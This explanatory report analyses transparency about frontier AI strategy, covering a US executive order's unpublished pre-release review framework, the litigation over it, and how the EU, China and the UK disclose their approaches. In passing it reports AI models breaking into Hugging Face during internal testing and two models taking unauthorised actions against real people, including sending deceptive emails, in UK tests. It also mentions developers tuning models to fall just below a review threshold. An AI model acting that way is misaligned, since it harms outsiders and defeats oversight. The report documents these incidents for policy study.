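# Transparency about Government and Company Strategies for Frontier AI

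## What transparency about AI strategy means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few developers that build them. A government's or company's AI strategy consists of its aims for frontier AI, the resources it commits, the rules it uses to make decisions, and the agreements it makes. Transparency about that strategy means that a given audience can learn, on an ongoing basis, what the government or company is doing and why, and can check this to some degree.

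Private companies build most frontier AI, and most of the activity is in the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest engines of AI innovation and credits the United States with forty notable models in 2024, against fifteen for China and three for Europe. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, how much work linked AI chips can do together) and China about 15 percent. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, while US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The people who best understand the models therefore work for the developers, and regulators have to ask them what is coming.

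Governments treat AI as a source of national power partly because of what it can already do. China has spent a decade on "military-civil fusion", a plan to get technology with both civilian and military uses to its armed forces faster. The US military used Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Governments also act on what AI might become. Segal writes that many leaders of the frontier developers think a machine surpassing humans in every field could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers are more sceptical. Countries without a frontier developer worry about depending on others. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch", according to *AI Sovereignty,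 Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a June 2026 workshop.

An actor with an AI strategy must decide what it wants and how much to spend on it in money and compute (the processing power that trains and runs models, counted in chips or arithmetic operations). It must also decide when a model is fit for release, which foreign buyers may have chips or models, what its armed forces may do with AI, and which deals to strike. Only some of these choices become public, often even within a single project. In *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, Chavez (2024) surveyed governments that were backing their own language models. He could give a budget for Singapore's (about $52 million) and Taiwan's ($7.4 million), but not for Spain's, Japan's or the United Arab Emirates'.

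### A relation with five terms

Political scientists were debating transparency long before anyone applied the word to AI, and some came to treat it as a relationship between an organisation and its observers rather than a quality of the organisation alone. Meijer (2013), in *Understanding the Complex Dynamics of Transparency*, defined it as the availability of information about an actor that lets others monitor the actor's workings or performance. On this view, "transparent" means little unless the speaker names both the observer and the observed. Meijer built on Oliver's 2004 description, which has three elements: an observer, something to observe, and a means of observing it.

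AI strategy needs a place for time as well. Developers increasingly put highly capable models to work inside the company, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out, and such use can come before any public release. A report that arrives after a year of it serves a different need from a report that arrives beforehand. With time included, transparency about AI strategy has five terms:

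1. Who discloses: the government, agency or company whose conduct is in question.
2. What: the aims, resources, rules or agreements at issue, at some stated level of detail.
3. To whom: a particular audience, which may be very small.
4. When: before a decision, while others can still influence it; after the decision; or only once something has gone wrong.
5. With what means of checking: documents, interviews, inspection, or nothing beyond the discloser's word.

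Disclosure is a single act of giving specified information to a specified audience, while transparency has to continue over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of how much large AI developers reveal, reports that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6.00 × 10²³ floating-point operations of training compute, but disclosed no such figure a year later. Readers in 2024 learned the figure but had no assurance that the company would disclose the next one.

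Transparency can cover events or processes, a distinction Meijer borrows from the public-administration scholar Heald. Events are an organisation's inputs and results, and processes are how it gets from one to the other. A ministry can publish how many chips it bought without revealing how it decided who would use them. For strategy, the process usually matters more, but it is also harder to see, because outsiders know it mainly through documents that officials write with their own purposes in mind. The definition of transparency should therefore include a means of checking what is disclosed, since otherwise any well-written account would qualify.

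### Six audiences

The public is the largest audience but the least able to check what it is told. Journalists, researchers and interest groups do most of the monitoring on its behalf. Every rival can also see whatever is made public, which gives officials a constant reason, and sometimes a convenient excuse, to publish less.

Unlike the public, a legislature can summon officials, demand papers, and withhold money. Meijer observes that parliaments around the world have used that power to get more and better information from governments.

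Another audience is the actor's own government, meaning regulators and security agencies for a company, or the rest of the executive for a ministry. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers signed at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, paired public transparency with further detail for trusted actors, including home governments, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). This is tiered disclosure, in which different audiences get different amounts of detail about the same matter. Charnock and colleagues apply the idea to models in internal use. They list what developers should reveal about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They intend the list for both system cards, which are public documents that describe a model, and the private periodic reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union call for.

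An ally that depends on American chips or models needs to know on what terms it could lose them, but does not need to know how the developer trained the models. The Stanford memo considers an "assured access" bargain, in which the United States guarantees access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. But it notes that many governments do not currently regard the United States as a credible long-term partner. Even with a complete and honest account of current American policy, an ally might still not know what the policy will be in three years.

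Transparency about AI strategy can extend to rivals. A state may want a rival to know certain things so that the rival does not mistake an accident for an attack, which would be the purpose of a hotline for AI incidents between Washington and Beijing. The rival may then learn things that the state's own citizens do not.

A trusted third party, such as an auditor, an inspectorate or a panel of scientists, sees a great deal but passes on only a conclusion or advice. Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed something close to this in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Developers would report safety-critical information to government and to other developers, who are also their commercial rivals. Independent experts from universities and civil society would receive the key parts and advise both government and developers.

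### Openness, explainability, verification and accountability

Openness, in current usage, means releasing the technology itself, whether model weights (the trained parameters), code or research methods. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, used the word more broadly, including openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly beneficial, but that openness about code and science could make the race between developers closer, perhaps until nobody could win it while using a safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. Transparency about strategy overlaps with the kinds of openness he favoured, so his concern about racing does not automatically apply to it. Arthur Kantrowitz used the word in an older, political sense in a 1989 essay, which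 *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* discusses. He meant public access to the information that public decisions require, which is close to what transparency means now.

Releasing a model openly and being transparent about it don't always go together. Anyone can download the United Arab Emirates' Falcon models, but Chavez could find no published budget for them. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, ranked in the top three of the 2025 transparency index even though it does not release its flagship model openly.

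Explainability concerns why a model produced a particular output. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) mentions image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. An engineer who discovers this learns something about the model but nothing about its developer's plans. A company could also publish its entire strategy while its own staff remained unable to explain the model's answers.

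Verification means checking a disclosed claim without relying on the discloser's word, and it can give the public very little information. According to Tran, Singapore's certification and audit schemes let outsiders rely on a firm's procedures without seeing the technical internals. Disclosure without verification is more common. Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to publish test results for their flagship models, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them.

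Accountability requires more than any of these. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens says transparency is not enough, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise it. The transparency index partly meets his definition. Its compilers question companies and judge them in public, and a bad score may embarrass a company. But the index lacks the obligation Bovens describes, because no company has to take part, and some important ones submitted no report in 2025. Accountability can also exist without public transparency. An official who loses a post after a secret inquiry has answered to a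 forum, even though the public saw none of it.

### Resources, rules and intentions

Resources are the easiest part of a strategy to disclose, because chips are physical objects with prices. France's upgrade of its Jean Zay supercomputer cost about $44 million and involved 1,456 Nvidia H100 chips, which an inspector could in principle count. But owners may not allow a count. China reportedly stopped taking part in the Top500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers, to keep its progress secret, and Wan and colleagues place training compute among the subjects on which AI companies are most opaque. Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for, since the same chips can train a translation system or a weapon.

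If an actor publishes its decision rules, anyone can compare its conduct with them, provided the rules are specific enough to show whether it complied. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act permits disclosure only when "strictly necessary". As Tran notes, the law does not define this standard, so whoever applies it in effect makes the rule. Some rules are never published, as when a government tests new models against a confidential framework.

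Worse, the published rule may not be the one the government follows. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies to which American firms may not ship goods, software or technology without a licence. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. By June 2026 none of them had appeared on the list, and the department had posted no additions since October. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cites sources who said the additions were held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An American exporter who consulted the list that spring could not have learned from it which companies the committee had judged dangerous or why they had not been added.

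Intentions are the hardest part of a strategy to verify, because an actor can misstate them and outsiders have nothing to measure. Even a sincere statement can go out of date. In 2017 Bostrom remarked that OpenAI had made openness part of its brand, but by the time of GPT-4, as Tran recounts, the company was presenting limited release as necessary for safety. Among the six developers that appear in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. These changes don't show that anyone lied in 2017 or 2023, but they suggest treating a declared intention as a forecast that the actor's spending and decisions may later contradict. A disclosure about aims is most useful when the actor also discloses resources and rules that outsiders can compare it with.

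### Three cases: open weights, a silent strategy, a closed briefing

DeepSeek publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wan and colleagues nevertheless class DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as influential open developers that are relatively opaque, with an average score of 30 out of 100. American officials also allege that DeepSeek has hidden ties to the Chinese state. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, alleged that the company's service sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company, and that the model's answers are slanted to fit party propaganda. These accusations come from a rival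 government, and Reuters did not name the official who made the most serious of them. Reporters could not reach DeepSeek for comment. According to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*, China's foreign ministry replied that Washington stretches the concept of national security to contain Chinese companies.

If some of these charges are true, the open release helps to check only one of them. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, ask it political questions and see how it answers. But nobody can tell from the weights who paid for the training, whose chips were used or what the developer owes to the authorities. A state may gain from having its developers release models openly, but the release reveals a capability without making the strategy any clearer.

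A national AI strategy that leaves out military use can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is accurate. Chavez found in 2024 that very few of the governments building AI infrastructure publicly mentioned defence or intelligence aims, and he inferred that they probably had such aims anyway. His inference had some support, since the French Armed Forces Ministry had recently announced plans for Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer, for work on defence AI. France was more transparent than governments that omit the subject, because its public knows that the machine is planned and that its work will be secret, even though it will not learn what runs on it. When a strategy document omits military use, a reader cannot tell whether the country has no military plans or is withholding them. The "what" in the definition therefore has to include which subjects the disclosure covers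 and which the actor has held back. Acknowledging that a subject has been withheld reveals much less than disclosing the withheld information.

In a classified briefing, an agency may describe its plans for frontier AI in great detail to a few legislators with security clearance. This makes the agency transparent to those legislators but not to anyone else. The briefing's value depends largely on when it happens and whether the legislators can check what they are told. They can object in time to influence a plan only if they hear of it before it takes effect. If they may not bring expert staff, keep notes or call other witnesses, they have to rely on the briefer's word.

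The briefing also amounts to accountability if the legislators can impose consequences. Bovens uses this possibility to distinguish being held to account from merely providing information, and he counts the power to block or amend decisions as a consequence. A committee that can cut the budget is therefore an accountability forum, but voters are not, because the members are not allowed to tell them what they heard. Keeping voters uninformed can also limit public debate. Meijer's example is the Pentagon Papers, whose publication changed the American debate about Vietnam because readers learned the government's reasons for fighting and began to ask whether its decisions had been lawful. If an agency can't publish what it told the legislators, it can at least announce the date and general subject of the briefing, so that the public knows somebody outside the executive had a chance to ask questions.

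### Ambiguity as a bargaining tool

A state can also benefit from being vague. Tran's paper is about "technological swing states", countries with substantial technical capacity and no exclusive allegiance to the United States or China. They cannot impose rules on the whole system, but both powers need them. Tran argues that large models are opaque even to their makers, and that the usual explanation tools supply plausible reasons after the fact without reconstructing how the model reached its output. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and compliance filings, and authority shifts towards whoever runs them. Since Washington and Beijing cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises, a country trusted by both can gain influence by certifying, translating or stalling. Such a country also has reason to postpone its commitments because it does not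 know which technology or bloc will prevail. Tran calls the result strategic opacity.

South Korea is the example of delay and hedging. It is a US ally, but it sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024. It was also on course to produce over 60 percent of the world's memory chips in 2025. When the United States restricted exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China in 2022, and tightened the limits in 2023, South Korea declined to pick a side. It negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. Tran compares the waivers to financial options, because they let South Korea postpone an irreversible choice. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them, and South Korea hedged further with a 100 trillion won fund, meant partly for domestic models.

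Singapore works with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects and offers each of them auditable procedures, including a Model AI Governance Framework it has kept updating since 2019. Tran calls this selective alignment. India practises "normative intermediation". At the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, it used its control of the agenda to move the discussion away from precaution and security towards development and inclusion.

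Only the Korean case is about keeping a choice unclear. Singapore gains influence by publishing its procedures, and India by heavily promoting phrases such as "AI for All", so both arguably benefit from a kind of transparency. Korea's leverage comes from memory chips and would survive even if every AI model became perfectly explainable, so the opacity of the models matters less in the Korean case than the theory requires. Tran acknowledges that the paper covers three countries, does not claim that their governments acted from conscious design, and uses the vocabulary of networks as an aid to thought, without a full causal theory. The evidence for Seoul consists mostly of public acts (waivers, a fund, a statute), which fit a government with no good options about as well as one that is being ambiguous on purpose.

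That uncertainty means the definition must allow for a government that has no decision to disclose. A government that has not chosen between two partners is not concealing a choice. It could disclose that it is undecided, and it could also publish the conditions under which it would commit to one of them. Publishing the conditions would weaken Seoul's bargaining position, because once both powers know them, each can offer the minimum. The "when" in the definition matters here, because a legislature or the public can reasonably ask now who will decide and which interests they will weigh, and wait until the deal is done to ask for the full reasoning. A state that refuses to explain itself even then can no longer cite the negotiation as a reason for secrecy.

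### Who asks for transparency, and why

According to U4, a centre for research on corruption, how people define transparency depends on who demands it and why. Voters and legislators mostly want accountability, so they ask about aims, money and the reasons for decisions. Regulators and independent scientists want safety, so they need to know what models can do and what precautions developers take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that a government with this knowledge can judge whether it has to intervene further. Rival governments want fewer surprises, while smaller companies and customers want fair competition, which Wan and colleagues list among the purposes of transparency along with corporate governance and the prevention of harm.

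These demands can conflict. A competitor would like to see the training methods that a security agency most wants to protect, and a diplomat may prefer that a rival learn of an accident before the press does. Meijer also describes transparency as redistributing power from insiders with privileged access to outsiders without it, and he expects people to push for it or resist it according to what they stand to gain. Governments' own conduct fits that expectation. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 58 percent of countries have some framework for AI transparency and explainability, but only 18 percent require disclosure of the AI systems that government itself uses. The index covers AI systems in general, not frontier strategy.

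## What governments tell their own public

In June 2026 the US government set out to examine the most capable AI models before their release. It published the order that began this work but has refused to publish the resulting procedure. The refusal has led to protest letters, a lawsuit and an official index of withheld records, so outsiders can see in some detail what the government is keeping back and on what grounds.

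### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to test what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that designation. By the same deadline, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The order does not classify this framework.

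Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order sets this period before the model's release to "other trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, though press accounts usually describe it as coming before public release. The government therefore gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else. The period never begins for a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

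| Part of section 3 | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 3(a) | That it exists, that it measures cyber capabilities, and that the NSA's director designates models | The tests, the threshold and the results, unless officials choose to share them with developers and researchers |
| Asking whether a model is covered, 3(b)(i) | That developers may ask | The working definition and the time an answer takes |
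| Government access, 3(b)(ii) | The 30-day maximum, and the subjects that the terms should cover (confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property) | The terms themselves, and what officials may do with what they learn |
| Trusted partners, 3(b)(iii) | That developers and officials choose them together | Their names, the criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Limits, 3(c) | That section 3 authorises no mandatory licensing | The legal basis for the framework |

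Only the first row's secrecy comes from the order itself. The order also has gaps unrelated to secrecy. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that it never defines "covered frontier model" and provides no new money. The order also doesn't set out what happens after officials examine a model. It has no pass mark, no deadline for an answer and no route of appeal, so any such terms would have to be in the framework.

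### A framework for the companies in the room

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been ready by the deadline, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. When asked about the contents, the official said that the fact that they were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials went through the document with invited companies. The White House did not plan to release it, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), citing three people familiar with the discussions. Semafor reported that officials also told the companies about plans for the White House to hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

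Outsiders know about the contents from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would share the work, and they preferred to receive models that were nearly ready for release. If this account is right, even a developer that had read the framework could not be sure whether its model was covered.

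Open-weight models fall outside the framework, apparently by design. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies that make them are unsure whether they could submit one anyway. Some see the exclusion as a lighter burden, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models with what looks like government approval. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most.

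### Letters, a lawsuit and 132 pages

On 3 August, five senators sent the administration a letter with nine questions (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They asked what standards and legal authority officials use to restrict a model, who decides, and how a company can offer evidence or appeal. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked the president to release the framework (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns against regulation. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that a framework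 known only to the largest developers could entrench those developers' models, and said that Congress was drafting AI legislation without having seen the framework.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over executive power, filed information requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access to models. It is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

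Protect Democracy based its case for speed partly on GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order had called for. The White House launched GOLD EAGLE in July with a press release that named no participating company, terms or legal authority. Congress then had to decide whether to renew the liability protections the clearinghouse depends on, which were due to lapse on 30 September. Protect Democracy also argued that developers release models so often that information about the rules could be out of date within weeks. It contrasted the government's silence with the response to a July incident in which OpenAI's models, during internal testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside evaluators had published long technical accounts of the failure.

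The first response to the lawsuit was 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes images of many pages redacted in grey. Marcus could learn little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the conversation. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records.

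On 30 October the government refused that too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small outlet's account of the government's letter and index, reports that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. It had not been published by early December 2026.

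Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that a company's chance of early access depends partly on whether it was already a developer's customer. The government cited a draft of an executive order from May as the framework's legal authority, but it also withheld that draft.

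The government's grounds for withholding the framework are harder to reconcile with what officials said in August. It invoked the national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which applies only to properly classified material, and wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Officials may have classified some or all of the document after the August remark, the official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may be claiming more than the exemption allows. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on them.

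### The argument for publication

The critics' case has three premises:

1. The government influences which frontier models developers release, when, and to whom.
2. People affected by those decisions should be able to know the rules behind them.
3. Security can justify withholding some details, but not the definitions, the criteria or the procedure.

If all three hold, the government should publish the framework with redactions. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework secret, so the replies have to come from the order, the index and outside commentators.

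### Is the scheme really voluntary?

Against the charge of control, the order provides that participation is voluntary and that nothing in section 3 creates a licence. Events in June make this less reassuring. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including employees inside the United States, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Protect Democracy says that the department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply and relied on an export-control power that no official had used before to control access to an AI model.

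The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. According to the senators, officials later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the department negotiated privately for eighteen days. On 26 June they restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls entirely. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

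OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, bases its argument mainly on these events. The think tank signed the September letter and is a harsh critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute has also called the arrangement "de facto licensing".

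The June restriction on Anthropic came seven weeks before the date on the framework and rested on a different legal power, so it is not evidence of what the framework contains. It does show what the government can do to a company that displeases it, and any developer deciding whether to volunteer will know that. The Congressional Research Service raised the opposite possibility, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in coverage. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that nothing obliges the government or the companies to disclose who took part, so outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

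Even if no developer felt any pressure, officials would still receive models early and help decide which firms got them next. A software company left off the partner list would be competing against firms with a better tool, though it never agreed to the arrangement. The reply that developers take part voluntarily therefore weakens the claim that the government decides which models come out, but it barely weakens the claim that the government influences who gets them and when.

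### Who needs to know the rules

Some companies the framework might apply to have not seen it, so its secrecy cannot be fully defended on the grounds that the companies it covers know its terms. Semafor found concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. In that respect, the secrecy works against the framework's purpose. Allies also do not know whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner.

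Customers, competitors and voters, by contrast, have an interest in being able to detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but without published names or criteria, the public could not find out if it did.

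Showing the framework to congressional committees in private would meet part of this demand. Members could compare the administration's decisions with its rules, and the senators argued that officials owe Congress at least that when they use powers it delegated. The excluded companies would gain nothing from a private briefing. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, told Fortune that this oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

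### What security can justify withholding

Two worries about publication concern the benchmark, which the order classifies and which Protect Democracy left out of its request. The first is that a developer could tune a model to score just below a known threshold. The second is that a foreign intelligence service could work out which cyber capabilities the United States considers dangerous or useful. Hiding the framework from the public also doesn't prevent developers from gaming the threshold, because the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers.

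Publishable criteria are harder to separate from secret thresholds than the coalition letter implies. "State-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" is too vague for anyone to game or to use as guidance. A definition precise enough for a developer to apply would start to reveal what the NSA tests for. Security might therefore justify a vaguer public definition than critics want, but it is much harder to see how it justifies hiding who makes a decision, how long they have, and whether a company can appeal.

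The partners' names are the hardest item to publish. The government treats them as confidential commercial information, and attackers might also use a published list to learn which hospitals or utilities have an unreleased model. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would avoid both problems.

The US government has itself published cyber results for American models. Those results disclosed no threshold, but they seem at least as sensitive as a description of a review procedure. They appeared on 23 July, eight days before the date on the withheld framework, in a joint assessment by the US testing centre and Britain's AI Security Institute. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the assessment compared the cyber performance of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with that of leading closed models. In a test based on 41 recent software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary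 code execution, which means making the target run whatever an attacker chooses. The most capable closed models did so on about twenty. Leading American models were also well ahead on a simulated corporate network.

Another defence, made in a Semafor column, is that there is little to publish yet. The columnist argues that nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the framework is really useful for giving the government early notice of what is coming, including cyber capabilities it would want to keep private anyway. The reported lack of definitions is consistent with the first point. But publishing a thin document would do little harm, and it would show readers that the government has no settled standard, which matters to anyone relying on the review. The government also maintains that the document is sensitive enough to cause grave damage. Both could be true if the seven pages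 contained little of substance apart from one dangerous paragraph, but officials could then redact that paragraph, and they maintain that they cannot separate out any part for release.

The critics are partly right. There is a strong case for publishing the procedure and the selection criteria, but a weak one for publishing every partner's name. The case for a precise definition depends on what the tests measure.

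### The testing centre stops publishing

Published test results could have made up for some of the missing rules. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used to release reports on how AI systems performed. It has stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why. CAISI was still publishing in late July, when it released its Kimi K3 assessment.

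The Associated Press found no official explanation for the halt in publication. The centre has an annual budget of about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director lost the job within days in April, and his successor resigned a few months later. In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings, though others think the move might bring the centre more money and attention. The halt alone does not show a decision to conceal information, because a small body with no permanent leader might stop publishing without being ordered to.

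The federal road safety agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public, according to the Associated Press. By contrast, the public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for government review because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, mentioned it to Axios and called the process "productive". The government has published no assessment of its own to compare with this one from the company under review.

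### What China, the EU and the UK publish

The EU has put its rules for the most capable models into a statute, the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, may argue that its model should not be classified this way, and can later ask for a reassessment. The Commission must publish a list of the models that are. Outsiders can therefore read the threshold, the procedure and the route for objections, which is most of what the American senators requested. Publishing a compute threshold reveals nothing about cyber tests, but a developer could try to stay just under it, so the EU's example addresses the concern about exposing capabilities better than the concern about gaming. Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military,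 defence or national security purposes.

China reviews many chatbots before launch and publishes much of the test it uses. Its rules, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from providers whose services could sway public opinion. Much of the test concerns political content and other forbidden speech, so it is not equivalent to the NSA's benchmark. A public technical standard from 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of 90 percent. In the United States, by contrast, developers outside the August briefings cannot read even the definition of a covered model.

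China has also published its broad aims for AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and endorsed military-civil fusion. It gave no overall budget and did not explain how the armed forces would use the technology.

The British government publishes more about its testing than the American government now does. In March 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, at about £65 an attempt. The AI Security Institute has also disclosed its own failures. Nolan reports that it admitted two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July, including sending deceptive emails, after it had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. But the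 institute tests models by agreement with their developers and chooses which evaluations to release, and Britain has no published threshold like the EU's. When Axios asked about the American framework, the British government did not respond and the EU declined to comment, so neither told people in Europe whether their governments expected early access.

### Governments' own use of AI

Governments disclose much less about their own security uses of AI than about the rules they set for companies. Three days after Executive Order 14409, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals". This discloses an aim and some general conditions about reliability and legality, but not which decisions the models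 inform.

The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation, sued the Defense Department for refusing to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI (Democracy Defenders Fund, *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records*, 2026). There is even less public information about AI in diplomacy. The June order does not mention diplomats' use of AI, and the administration has not said whether it would consider asking foreign governments for something in return for early access to a model, or what they might have to offer.

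Governments can also keep advice on military technology from the public. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on emerging military technologies, with Elon Musk as one of its leaders. Musk's SpaceX has also signed the White House Accord, the administration's voluntary safety agreement with AI companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Three watchdog groups sued, arguing that federal law requires such a panel to open its meetings and records. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records but has not yet decided whether the public may see them.

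## What companies disclose about their plans and unreleased models

The review period in the American framework begins when a developer is about to share a model with outsiders. By then the developer's own staff have usually worked with the model for weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives dates for several models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer.

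Companies never release some models, or at least hold them back while launching weaker ones. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* concludes that the US government therefore has no visibility into the company. The institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier. Outsiders can hardly check that estimate because the models are undisclosed. One of the institute's examples, OpenAI's o3, is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI announced the model in December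 2024, four months before releasing it, so the public knew about it but could not yet use it.

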